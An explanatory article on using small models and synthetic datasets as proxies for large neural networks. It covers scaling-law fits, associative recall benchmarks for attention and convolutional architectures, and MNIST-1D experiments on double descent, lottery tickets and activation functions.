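# Small synthetic benchmarks as stand-ins for large neural networks: how to design and validate them

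## What a small proxy is and why researchers use one

Training a large neural network costs so much that researchers can seldom test a new idea at full size. Instead, they usually run a small, cheap experiment, with a tiny model, a tiny dataset or both, and hope the result also holds for the large system. Such an experiment is called a *proxy*. The large model or training run they care about is the *target*, and a conclusion *transfers* if it is true of the target as well as the proxy.

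Proxies have a mixed record. Several standard deep learning tools started out in experiments that run in a minute. But in 2020, small runs produced a rule for sizing language models that was badly off, and developers built some very large models in line with it before anyone corrected it.

### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. To train it, researchers repeatedly feed it examples, measure how wrong its outputs are using a quantity called the *loss*, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

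A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. For example, if the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model assigns "mat" a probability of 1/4 based on the preceding words, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the probability were 1/2, the loss would be about 0.69. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens, or the *perplexity*, which is the exponential of that average. An average loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

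*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, because for each token, each parameter requires two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program calculates the adjustments. A toy language model with 1 million parameters, trained on 20 million tokens of text, needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021, took 5.76 × 10²³, nearly five billion times as many.

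Researchers make some choices before training begins. One is the *architecture*, the arrangement of computations in the network. For example, a network may use attention layers, which let each token draw directly on earlier ones, or recurrent layers, which carry a running memory along the sequence. Other choices are *hyperparameters*, settings that the network does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. Much of deep learning research consists of comparing options like these, and the reliable way to compare two options is to train a model with each.

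### The standard scaling law

Loss falls as models and datasets grow, regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula to it. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss at the end of training, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for finite model size, where *A* sets its size and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. *B* and β do the same for the penalty for training on finite data.

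The formula's originally published constants fit poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a figure and refitted the formula. They traced the poor fit to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounding. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their refitted constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

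Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Raising 10⁹ to the power 0.3478 gives about 1,350, so the size penalty is 482.01 / 1,350 = 0.357. The data penalty works out at 0.356. The predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530,

a perplexity of about 12.6. For a model of 134 million parameters and 2.68 billion tokens, the same sum is

1.817 + 0.719 + 0.742 = 3.278,

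a perplexity of about 26.5. Making model and data about 7.5 times larger halves both penalties and leaves *E* where it was. More text alone would not close the gap: even with unlimited data, the smaller model could not get below 1.817 + 0.719 = 2.536, which is roughly where the larger one lands after 20 billion tokens.

Both examples deliberately use 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best split of a fixed compute budget. With that budget, every extra parameter means fewer tokens. The split is *compute-optimal* when a small shift either way would not lower the loss, which happens when α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the two sides are 0.124 and 0.130, so it is nearly compute-optimal. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the ratio stays near 20 even under different ways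 of counting the original models' parameters, which disagree by up to 15.2%. However, the ratio accounts only for training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run will train a smaller one on far more data.

### What a small run saves

If data grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the exchange rate: one run at 1 billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. (Their sizes are rounded; the ratios are 8, 32 and 256, and squaring them gives the counts.)

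In their own study, they trained 1,535 models at those three small sizes to compare two architectures. By the same arithmetic, all these runs together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at 1 billion parameters. The 256 runs at 134 million parameters account for 4 of those 4.6, while the 639 runs at 4 million parameters together used about a hundredth of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run.

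Savings on this scale matter because most research and development compute spending goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest covers experiments, but also generating synthetic data and training models that were never released. In a much smaller project, the development of the speech model Moshi, the final run took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and the training phase (*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, 2026).

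*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a lab that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. "Size" has to mean compute here, because a model with only 32 times fewer parameters already gives that saving.

### From handwritten digits to language models

The practice is older than language models. For years the field's default test bed was MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, which dates from 1994 and was released in 1998, according to *Cold Case* (2019). In *Scaling down Deep Learning*, Greydanus (2020) compares MNIST to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because a generation takes days and costs almost nothing. A strong MNIST classifier trains in less than a minute. Greydanus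 lists dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), the Adam training algorithm and generative adversarial networks, which produce images, among the inventions that began as MNIST experiments. MNIST eventually became too easy to separate good designs from better ones. Even simple models now exceed 95% accuracy, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), and the best reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Meanwhile, researchers' interest in large systems had shifted to language models. After Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that language-model loss follows power laws over many orders of magnitude, the typical proxy became a small language model plus a fitted curve.

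### Smaller models, smaller data, generated data

Experiments with MNIST and with a small language model take little compute for different reasons, and it matters which part of the target a researcher has shrunk. Shrinking the model lowers the parameter count *N*. Shrinking the data lowers the token count *D* or makes each example smaller. Using fewer parameters or tokens raises the loss but leaves *E*, *A*, *B* and the exponents unchanged. As long as the formula holds, the small run therefore lies on the same loss surface as the target, and the researcher can hope to extrapolate from one to the other.

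Generated text or images have their own irreducible error and their own exponents, if they follow a power law at all, so no single surface joins the proxy to the target. But in a *synthetic task*, where a program produces the examples, the researcher knows the structure of the problem exactly and can make it harder or easier by changing a *difficulty parameter* such as sequence length or noise level, which isn't possible with a fixed set of scanned digits. The examples can also be tiny. An MNIST image is 784 numbers, while an example in MNIST-1D, Greydanus's generated replacement, is 40.

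Being unable to compare losses on synthetic data with losses on real text is a serious drawback. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that language models with equal loss have equal abilities, and they stress that this holds only while the training data stays the same. A loss of 0.5 on a synthetic task therefore can't be used directly to infer loss on real text. Results from synthetic data can transfer only if they are of another kind, such as an ordering of designs or an explanation of why something happens.

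### Four uses of a proxy

Researchers can use a small proxy to find the mechanism behind a puzzling behavior in neural networks. Greydanus describes reproducing the behavior on a toy problem, then removing suspected causes one at a time until it disappears. The proxy's scores don't need to resemble the target's. The researcher does need to find an intervention that turns the effect on and off in the proxy, then show that the same intervention works in the target, because a small network can show the same effect for a different reason. That second check may take only one or two large runs, which makes this the use of a proxy that needs the least compute.

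A proxy used to rank candidate designs has to preserve only their order. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained well-known image architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked the same as on ImageNet, although accuracies generally do not carry over between datasets. This gives some reason for optimism about orderings, but the experiment tested a change of data rather than a change of scale.

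Lourie and colleagues used 1,535 small models to compare two designs of the transformer, the standard attention-based architecture, across a range of scales. One design rescales the network's internal signals before each sublayer (pre-norm) and the other after it (post-norm), a choice that took the field nearly three years to settle. Pre-norm won over the range they tested, in agreement with current practice. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair whose answer was already known, and a random guess would have been right half the time. Training ten candidates at both small and large scale would give 45 pairs, enough for the proxy's *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs it orders correctly, to become informative.

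Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can typically afford to train their largest model only once, so they must choose its settings in advance. The best values usually change with model size, and one small experiment cannot show how. The researcher needs to find the best values at several sizes and a rule that connects them.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run length, which made short runs look worse than necessary, and noted that many of its models had fewer than 100 million parameters. They then tested their rule at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model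 with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, which followed the bad rule, and 1.974 for Chinchilla. This small difference matters because a well-proportioned model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

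**Forecasting a large model's score.** This is the most demanding use because the number itself has to be right. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) presents such forecasts as a way to reduce the risk of expensive runs, and they may be good enough for a developer deciding whether to fund a run at all. They are less useful for choosing between similar options. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* reports that researchers who fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws put the best achievable error at about 4%. On a loss near 2, that is 0.08, three times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Two forecasts that err in the same direction can still rank the models correctly, but researchers have to check that they do.

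A forecast therefore needs larger runs that played no part in the fit, and an honest margin of error. The second is easy to get wrong. The original Chinchilla fit came with an interval so narrow that, by the estimate of Besiroglu and colleagues, it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of small runs and got curves that agreed near the data and drifted apart further out, largely because the estimates of irreducible error varied so much. (Small models are also hard to fit laws to in the first place unless the researcher tunes them thoroughly.)

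Forecasting a model's score on a particular benchmark is even harder than forecasting its loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

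## Choosing the behaviour the proxy must keep

A generated dataset leaves out almost everything in real text, so before writing a generator the researcher has to decide which behavior of the large model to preserve. The safest way is to start from a difference measured in real models, work out which predictions cause it, and build a task that contains those predictions and little else. It is riskier to pick a skill that sounds important, write a task for it, and assume that any design that passes is good. In 2022 and 2023, designers of new architectures relied on a small test of *associative recall*, which means returning the value that followed a given key earlier in the same input. Their designs passed the test but still had trouble with recall in real text.

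### The single-query recall task

An attention layer compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the input length. One family of cheaper replacements is the *gated convolution*. A convolution computes its output at position *i* as a weighted sum over earlier inputs,

$$y_i = \sum_{j \ge 0} k_j\, u_{i-j}$$

where $u_{i-j}$ is the input *j* positions back and $k_j$ is a learned weight. The weight depends only on the distance *j*, whereas in attention it depends on what the two tokens are. Gating brings back some dependence on content by multiplying the result, number by number, with a transformed copy of the input.

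Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested two-layer models on inputs like "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the right answer is 2 because 2 followed the earlier "a". The sequences were 20 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 10. Attention scored 100%, while two earlier attention-free layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86% and 78%. The team then designed a layer, H3, to do this kind of lookup, and it scored 99.8%. On real web text, a 125-million-parameter H3 model reached a perplexity of 21.0, against 20.6 for a transformer and 24 or more for the two older layers.

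They concluded that better results on the synthetic task carry over to natural language. This was reasonable, because the one new layer that solved the task was also by far the best of the three on text. However, S4D beat Gated State Spaces on recall but lost to it on text, 24.9 to 24.0, so the task did not reliably rank the weaker designs. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used recall tasks in the same way to design Hyena, another gated convolution. They reported that it matched a transformer's perplexity on the Pile, a large public text collection, with 20% less compute.

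### Finding where the gap is

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained attention models and gated convolutions on real text, using the same 10 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. The models had about 70, 160 and 360 million parameters. Attention had lower perplexity than the best gated convolution at every size, by 2.14, 0.59 and 0.35 points respectively.

An average like that doesn't show what the weaker model is bad at, so the team sorted the individual predictions. Raw text has no labels for the tokens that require recall, so they used a rule of thumb. A token counts as a recall token if it completes a *bigram* (two consecutive tokens) that has already occurred in the same input and that occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can memorize. In one of their examples, a story mentions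 a bistro called the Maison Bergey and names it again more than 700 tokens later. The attention model completes the name the second time, but RWKV, another of the gated convolutions, does not.

Only 6.4% of tokens met the rule for recall tokens, but the models differed much more on these than on the rest. At 360 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 1.98 on recall tokens, compared with 4.81 for H3. On all other tokens, attention had a perplexity of 10.62 and H3 had 11.00.

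To turn this into a share of the overall gap, Arora and colleagues multiplied the loss difference on recall tokens by the proportion *p* of such tokens, then divided by the loss difference over all tokens:

$$\text{share} = \min\left(\frac{p\,(\ell_{\text{recall}}^{\text{model}} - \ell_{\text{recall}}^{\text{attention}})}{\ell_{\text{all}}^{\text{model}} - \ell_{\text{all}}^{\text{attention}}},\; 1\right)$$

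For the H3 model above, the loss differences are ln(4.81/1.98) = 0.888 on recall tokens and ln(10.38/9.44) = 0.095 overall. With *p* = 0.064, the share is about 60%. The published value of 65.8% corresponds to a *p* closer to 7%. The share is capped at 1 because some models do slightly better than attention on everything except recall, which would otherwise push it above 100%.

Averaged over H3, Hyena and RWKV at the three sizes, the share is 82%. The nine values range from 58% to 100%, and three are at the cap. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Improving Recall in Convolutional Language Models*, covered 14 models instead of 17 and reported an average of 76%. For a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, the share was only 40%. The 82% average therefore applies to a particular set of small models, and at the largest size tested most of the gap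 had other sources. The recall deficit was still large at that size. The 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, worse than the 2.41 of an attention model with 70 million parameters.

The rule also misses looser kinds of recall, such as picking up a synonym of an earlier phrase. But it takes little compute and finds some of the relevant predictions, which was enough here.

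### Why the older task hid the problem

Gated convolutions solved the synthetic recall task almost perfectly but failed at recall in real text. Arora and colleagues attribute this difference to the design of the task, which had one query per input, always in the last position, and a vocabulary of at most 40 tokens. Real text can require many lookups in a single pass, at positions not known in advance, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

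Vocabulary size probably matters because of how a layer like H3 looks up keys. Fu and colleagues describe how the layer handles one particular key. It stores the current token if the previous token was that key, and outputs the stored token when the key appears again. A layer dozens of numbers wide has room for a separate detector for each of 10 possible tokens, but not for each of 8,000.

The replacement, *multi-query associative recall*, asks for several values in each input:

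> A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. If each answer occupies the position after its key, the second A comes 10 positions after the first. For C, F and E the distance is 8, and for B it is 16. The model has to look back different distances within the same input, and those distances change in the next input. Attention handles this easily because it matches tokens by content. A convolution applies one fixed set of weights over distances to every query in every input.

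The generator splits a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into keys and values. It starts each input with a list of random key-value pairs, then repeats each key at a distance drawn from a power law. The team chose that distribution because the distances between repeated phrases in the Pile follow it. Most phrases recur within 100 tokens, and a few recur much later. The most important difficulty parameters are the number of pairs and the length of the sequence.

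Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, varying the *width*, the number of values that represent each token. Attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64. The gated convolutions got above 90% accuracy only when the width was at least equal to the sequence length. For 512 tokens, they therefore needed at least eight times the width of the attention model, which makes a square weight matrix at least 64 times as large.

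The team also proved that attention can solve the task with a number of parameters that doesn't depend on sequence length. Their proofs for convolutions only show that certain sizes are enough, so the claim that convolutions *need* to grow rests on the experiments. Those results depend partly on tuning. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found that a finer search over learning rates lets some recurrent models succeed at small widths, though Hyena still lagged.

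### Did the fix work on real text?

If missing recall causes the gap, then adding recall and nothing else should close it. Arora and colleagues tested this on BaseConv, a stripped-down gated convolution of their own, by giving it three attention layers that operate only at selected positions. In one version the selected positions were the tokens that had already occurred in the input, and in another the model learned which ones to pick. A control version picked positions at random. These are the perplexities on the Pile for models of about 160 million parameters (125 million for pure attention):

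| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| BaseConv | 12.90 | 8.68 | 13.29 |
| BaseConv + attention at random positions | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.83 |
| BaseConv + attention at repeated tokens | 11.06 | 2.70 | 12.19 |
| BaseConv + attention at learned positions | 11.06 | 3.20 | 12.14 |
| BaseConv + attention everywhere | 9.57 | 2.01 | 10.76 |

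Attention at repeated tokens closed 97.4% of the overall gap (1.84 of 1.89 points). At 360 million parameters, it lowered BaseConv's perplexity from 11.01 to 9.54, compared with 9.44 for pure attention.

The random control makes this convincing because it tests whether any extra attention would have helped. At the smaller size, random placement did help, closing about 41% of the gap, but at the larger size it made the model worse than plain BaseConv.

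The repaired model is a little worse at recall than the 97.4% figure implies. It still trails pure attention on recall tokens, 2.70 to 2.16, and makes up the difference by beating it on the other tokens. With attention at every position, the mixed model beats pure attention by a wide margin, mostly on tokens that the rule does not count as recall. The two kinds of layer evidently complement each other in ways that a recall task cannot measure.

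### Checks to make before building anything

The first thing to look for is a measured gap, which single-query recall did not have behind it. The behaviour should appear in the target or the closest existing model to it, and checking for it usually takes no training. Arora and colleagues could not apply their bigram rule to published 7-billion-parameter models because they could not count rare pairs without access to the training data. Instead, they gave the models prompts containing 16 to 256 random key–value pairs. RWKV got worse as the number of pairs rose, but Llama 2, an attention model, did not. The two models had different training data, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture from this test, but the result does show that the failure still occurs at that size.

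The proxy then has to reproduce the failure as well as the success. A researcher can check this with two designs already known to differ on the target. On the single-query task, attention scored 100%, but H3, the weaker design on the target, scored 99.8%. If a good and a bad design both pass, the task can't show whether a third is good.

Finally, a change that is known to help the target should also help the proxy, preferably under the same conditions. *Sliding-window attention*, which lets each token attend only a fixed distance back, is one example. In the multi-query task, a 32-token window works for up to 16 pairs, which fill exactly 32 positions, but accuracy falls with more pairs. An 8-token window fails throughout. On the Pile, adding a 64-token window to Hyena barely changed its perplexity (11.60 to 11.57), while a 256-token window reduced it to 10.65. In both settings, the change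 helps only if the window is long enough. This check catches proxies that fail for the wrong reason, for instance because the small model was badly tuned.

### What researchers have found since 2025

Newer architectures have mostly moved from convolutions to *linear attention*, a recurrent design that stores the past in a matrix of fixed size. For each token the layer computes a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, and then updates and reads the matrix *S*:

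$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Every new pair goes into the same matrix, so pairs start to interfere with one another as it fills up.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, repeated the rare-bigram measurement on four such architectures with 340 million parameters. Recall tokens made up only 1.7% of their text, partly because they used a different corpus and tokenizer. The loss was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than with standard attention on those tokens, and between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher on all others.

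The architectures therefore still differ most per token on recall, but recall no longer accounts for most of the average gap. With these figures, the 2023 formula gives recall a share of roughly 7% of the gap for DeltaNet, 16% for the second architecture and 20% for the third. These shares are approximate because the published differences have only two decimals. The fourth architecture, Kimi Delta Attention, has a slightly lower average loss than standard attention, so it has no gap to account for.

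Lindqvist and Orvieto also used the multi-query task to measure memory. With a vocabulary of 8,192, a layer retrieves about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state, almost regardless of how many parameters it has. After adjusting this ratio for a larger vocabulary, they predicted that one layer of their language models could hold about 3,600 pairs. The small task predicted capacity well. When they trained single layers of that size on 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention 3,018. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) also relates recall to state size, for another recurrent architecture.

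Yet the trained language models used this memory poorly. When a 2,048-token passage appeared twice in a row, the standard attention model predicted 95.4% of the second copy correctly, while DeltaNet predicted 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did barely better than if it had never seen the first copy. After some further training on copying, it reached 99.8%.

The 2023 work did not bring out one limitation of the multi-query task. A model trained on the task practices only recall, so its score reflects what the architecture *can* learn. In ordinary text, recall helps predict fewer than one token in fifty, so the model may not learn it. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the training instead of the architecture. During the last 20% of training, they repeated sentences within the input and gave extra weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. This closed the long-distance recall gap to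 a normally trained attention model for all four architectures, but raised perplexity on general text by about 2 points.

Li and Merrill (2026) found the same split between average loss and recall in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*. At 1 billion parameters, a purely recurrent model roughly matched a transformer on average loss. Its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher on tokens that complete a repeated five-token phrase, but it made up for this with lower loss on nouns, verbs and other content words that were not copies. In a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, a hybrid with both recurrent and attention layers beat the transformer overall, but its advantage almost vanished on long repeated phrases. Recall therefore can't explain why hybrids do better, so a researcher designing a hybrid needs a second proxy for whatever the recurrent layers contribute. Li and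 Merrill suspect that these layers help the model keep track of people and things as a text goes on, but they have not shown this.

It is also risky to infer *how* a large model does recall from how a small one does. Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on synthetic recall and found that transformers and most recurrent models solve it by different mechanisms. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found the same mechanism in both transformers and recurrent models, concentrated in a few components. They attribute the disagreement to the difference between shallow models on synthetic tasks and full language models on natural benchmarks.

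Some newer architecture papers now test recall on both synthetic data and real text. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), for example, reports synthetic recall alongside the loss on rare repeated bigrams in real text. The synthetic tests need harder settings, though. In *Voltic* (2026), seven models score above 99.8% on a standard version of multi-query recall, so the task can't separate them, just as the single-query task couldn't separate models in 2022. The study restores the differences by changing the pairs partway through the input and making some of them unreliable.

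## Building a tiny dataset from a generator

The recall tasks of 2022 and 2023 each isolate one skill. To compare networks more broadly, or to study how they train, a researcher needs a small general-purpose dataset. Greydanus built one in 2020 called MNIST-1D, a harder, smaller and adjustable replacement for MNIST. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (Greydanus and Kobak, 2024) extended the work. The generator is simple enough to describe in full. Some results on MNIST-1D also hold on larger datasets, and one does not.

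### From ten shapes to 5,000 examples

The generator starts from ten hand-made templates, one for each digit. A template is a sequence of 12 numbers that looks roughly like the digit when plotted as a line. To make an example, the program takes a template and alters it at random:

1. It pads the template with 36 to 60 blank points, for a total of 48 to 72.
2. It scales the shape, making it taller or flatter.
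3. It translates the shape, moving it along the sequence by up to 48 points.
4. It adds correlated noise, in which neighboring points rise and fall together, and a little independent noise, which it draws separately for each point. The default strengths are 0.25 and 0.02.
5. It shears the sequence, adding a slope that tilts the whole line.
6. It downsamples the result to 40 points.

The digit covers only about 7 to 10 of the 40 positions, so a classifier has to find it as well as recognize it. This favors convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position and can detect a shape wherever it appears.

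By default, the program makes 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, a total of 200,000 numbers, compared with about 55 million in MNIST. Greydanus and Kobak report that all their experiments run within minutes on a graphics processor, and often on an ordinary CPU.

### What the accuracies show

The dataset's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mnist1d*, compares four kinds of model and a person. The models include logistic regression, a linear model that scores each class by a weighted sum of the inputs; a fully connected network, in which every unit receives every input; and a GRU, which is a recurrent network.

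| | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, positions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | 99+% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | 99+% | 94% | 56% |
| GRU | 99+% | 91% | 57% |
| Human expert | 99+% | 96% | about 30% |

A linear model's accuracy on MNIST is within about 5 percentage points of the best network's. On MNIST-1D, a fully connected network scores 36 points higher than the linear model, and a convolutional network scores 26 points higher than the fully connected one.

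The convolutional network's 26-point advantage might come from a better size or better tuning rather than from its use of position. The last column tests this by giving each network's accuracy after the 40 positions are shuffled into a new random order, the same for every example. Shuffling destroys no information, and it doesn't affect the fully connected network, which has a separate weight for each input anyway. That network's accuracy stays at 68%. The convolutional network detects patterns among neighboring points, and its accuracy falls by 38 points, to below that of the fully connected network. Its advantage therefore depends on the order of the points. The unchanged 68% shows that shuffling doesn't make the task harder for every network.

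A person scores 96% and the convolutional network 94%, which suggests that the network's remaining errors aren't all on examples too noisy to classify. Greydanus and Kobak found that with more training data the network matches and then beats the person. Both the person and the network struggled most with 2s and 7s and made no mistakes on 3s or 6s, but no one or two digits accounted for most of the errors. If they had, overall accuracy would mostly have measured performance on those digits.

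### Double descent

A good toy dataset should also reproduce effects already seen in larger networks. One is *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises, then falls again as the number of parameters grows. The rise peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, where the model can only just fit the whole training set. Greydanus explains that effectively only one solution fits at this point, and it is very sensitive to wrong labels. Beyond the threshold, many solutions fit. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that in this range, larger models fit the training data about as well but can be more compressible, which means they have found a simpler solution.

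In a well-known demonstration on 4,000 MNIST digits, the threshold lies at about 40,000 parameters, which is the number of examples times the number of classes. By this rule, the full 60,000 digits would need 600,000 parameters to reach the threshold. Cutting the training set by a factor of 15 therefore cuts the network by the same factor. One pass through the data then takes 225 times less compute, so for this experiment, reducing the number of examples matters more than shortening each one.

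Greydanus reproduced double descent on MNIST-1D with a fully connected network in 25 minutes. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) had already reported it in machine translation and in image classifiers trained with some wrong labels on the small color photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the MNIST-1D result was not a new prediction about large networks. It did give researchers a quick way to study what moves or widens the peak in test error, which Greydanus says is still poorly understood.

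The effect is easy to miss in small experiments. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports results for fully connected networks of eight sizes, from 6,514 to 2.9 million parameters, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test accuracy rose with size from 89.7% to nearly 97% and then leveled off, with no dip near 100,000 parameters, where one was expected. This may be because the data had no wrong labels, or because the sizes were too far apart to catch a narrow dip.

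Short training can also distort the curve. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), which used 4,000 MNIST digits, the test error rose a second time for very wide networks. After 4,000 passes through the data at a suitable learning rate, the second rise disappeared, leaving the usual double descent. When a small experiment fails to show a known effect, the labels and the length of training are worth checking before attributing the failure to its size.

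Greydanus and Kobak also reproduced *guillotine regularization*, the practice of training a network without labels and then discarding its last few layers before using it for another task. *Guillotine Regularization* reports that discarding those layers can add more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs.

### Lottery tickets

Most trained networks still work after someone deletes, or *prunes*, a large share of their weights. The sparse network that remains usually trains badly from scratch, but Frankle and Carbin found exceptions in 2019, which they called *lottery tickets*. To find one, a researcher trains a network, deletes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again, usually repeating the cycle several times. The resulting sparse network can match or beat the full one.

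Greydanus found such tickets in a fully connected network on MNIST-1D, then investigated why they work. With 92% of the weights removed, the ticket outperformed the full network. It also did so when he reversed every sequence, which moves each point but keeps neighbors together. Shuffling the positions hurt the ticket much more. This suggests that pruning had adapted the network to the fact that nearby points are related.

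He then kept the pattern of surviving connections but gave them new random starting weights. Frankle and Carbin had reported that tickets lose their advantage when reinitialized this way, but his ticket still beat the full network, so at least part of the benefit came from the pattern of connections. He also counted how often surviving connections in the first layer were next to each other, and found that this happened far more often than it would by chance. Pruning had given the fully connected network some of the *local connectivity* that designers build into convolutional networks.

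Greydanus wrote that he would like to see whether large tickets do the same. Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) largely answer this in *Sifting out the features by pruning*. They trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on almost 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Each round of pruning removed 30% of the remaining weights, so reaching 1% took about 13 rounds. Accuracy rose from less than 9% to more than 12%. That is poor for ImageNet, but random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%. The surviving connections of a first-layer unit came from pixels close to one another, and the best-connected units resembled the edge and color detectors of a convolutional network.

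The main finding therefore holds on much larger and more natural data, although the network was still simple. Pellegrini and Biroli adjusted the recipe by resetting the weights to their values after 1,000 training steps, because earlier work had found that complex networks and datasets often need this. Their main result also held when they used the original starting values.

Pellegrini and Biroli also found that local connectivity depends on the amount of data. As they reduced the ImageNet training set toward 2% of its original size, the benefit of pruning disappeared and the surviving connections began to look random. They attribute this to random variation in the weights, which hides the signal when there is too little data. Yet 2% of ImageNet is about 26,000 images, over six times as many as MNIST-1D has. MNIST-1D's 4,000 examples are probably enough because its ten shapes are much simpler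 than photographs. If Greydanus had shrunk ImageNet to 4,000 images instead of generating an easier task, he would probably have found no local connectivity.

### An activation function that did not transfer

Each unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an *activation function*. The most common one, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Greydanus used MNIST-1D to search for a better one, starting from an existing function, ELU, and using a small second network to adjust its shape. Because every step of training is differentiable, he could calculate how a small change in the function would affect a classifier's training loss over the last 200 steps of a short run, and then adjust the function by gradient descent to lower that loss.

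The learned function clearly beat the common activation functions ReLU, ELU and Swish on MNIST-1D. When Greydanus put it into convolutional networks and trained them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ranked in the middle by final test loss. It was still especially good at lowering the training loss early, which is what he had optimized it for.

So the search found something that carried over, but it wasn't what Greydanus wanted. Part of the problem was the objective, which a larger dataset alone might not have fixed. He suspected that repeating the search with larger models and datasets would produce a function at least as good as the best hand-designed ones. His experiment doesn't show whether he was right, because the transfer test changed the data, the architecture and the measure of success all at once.

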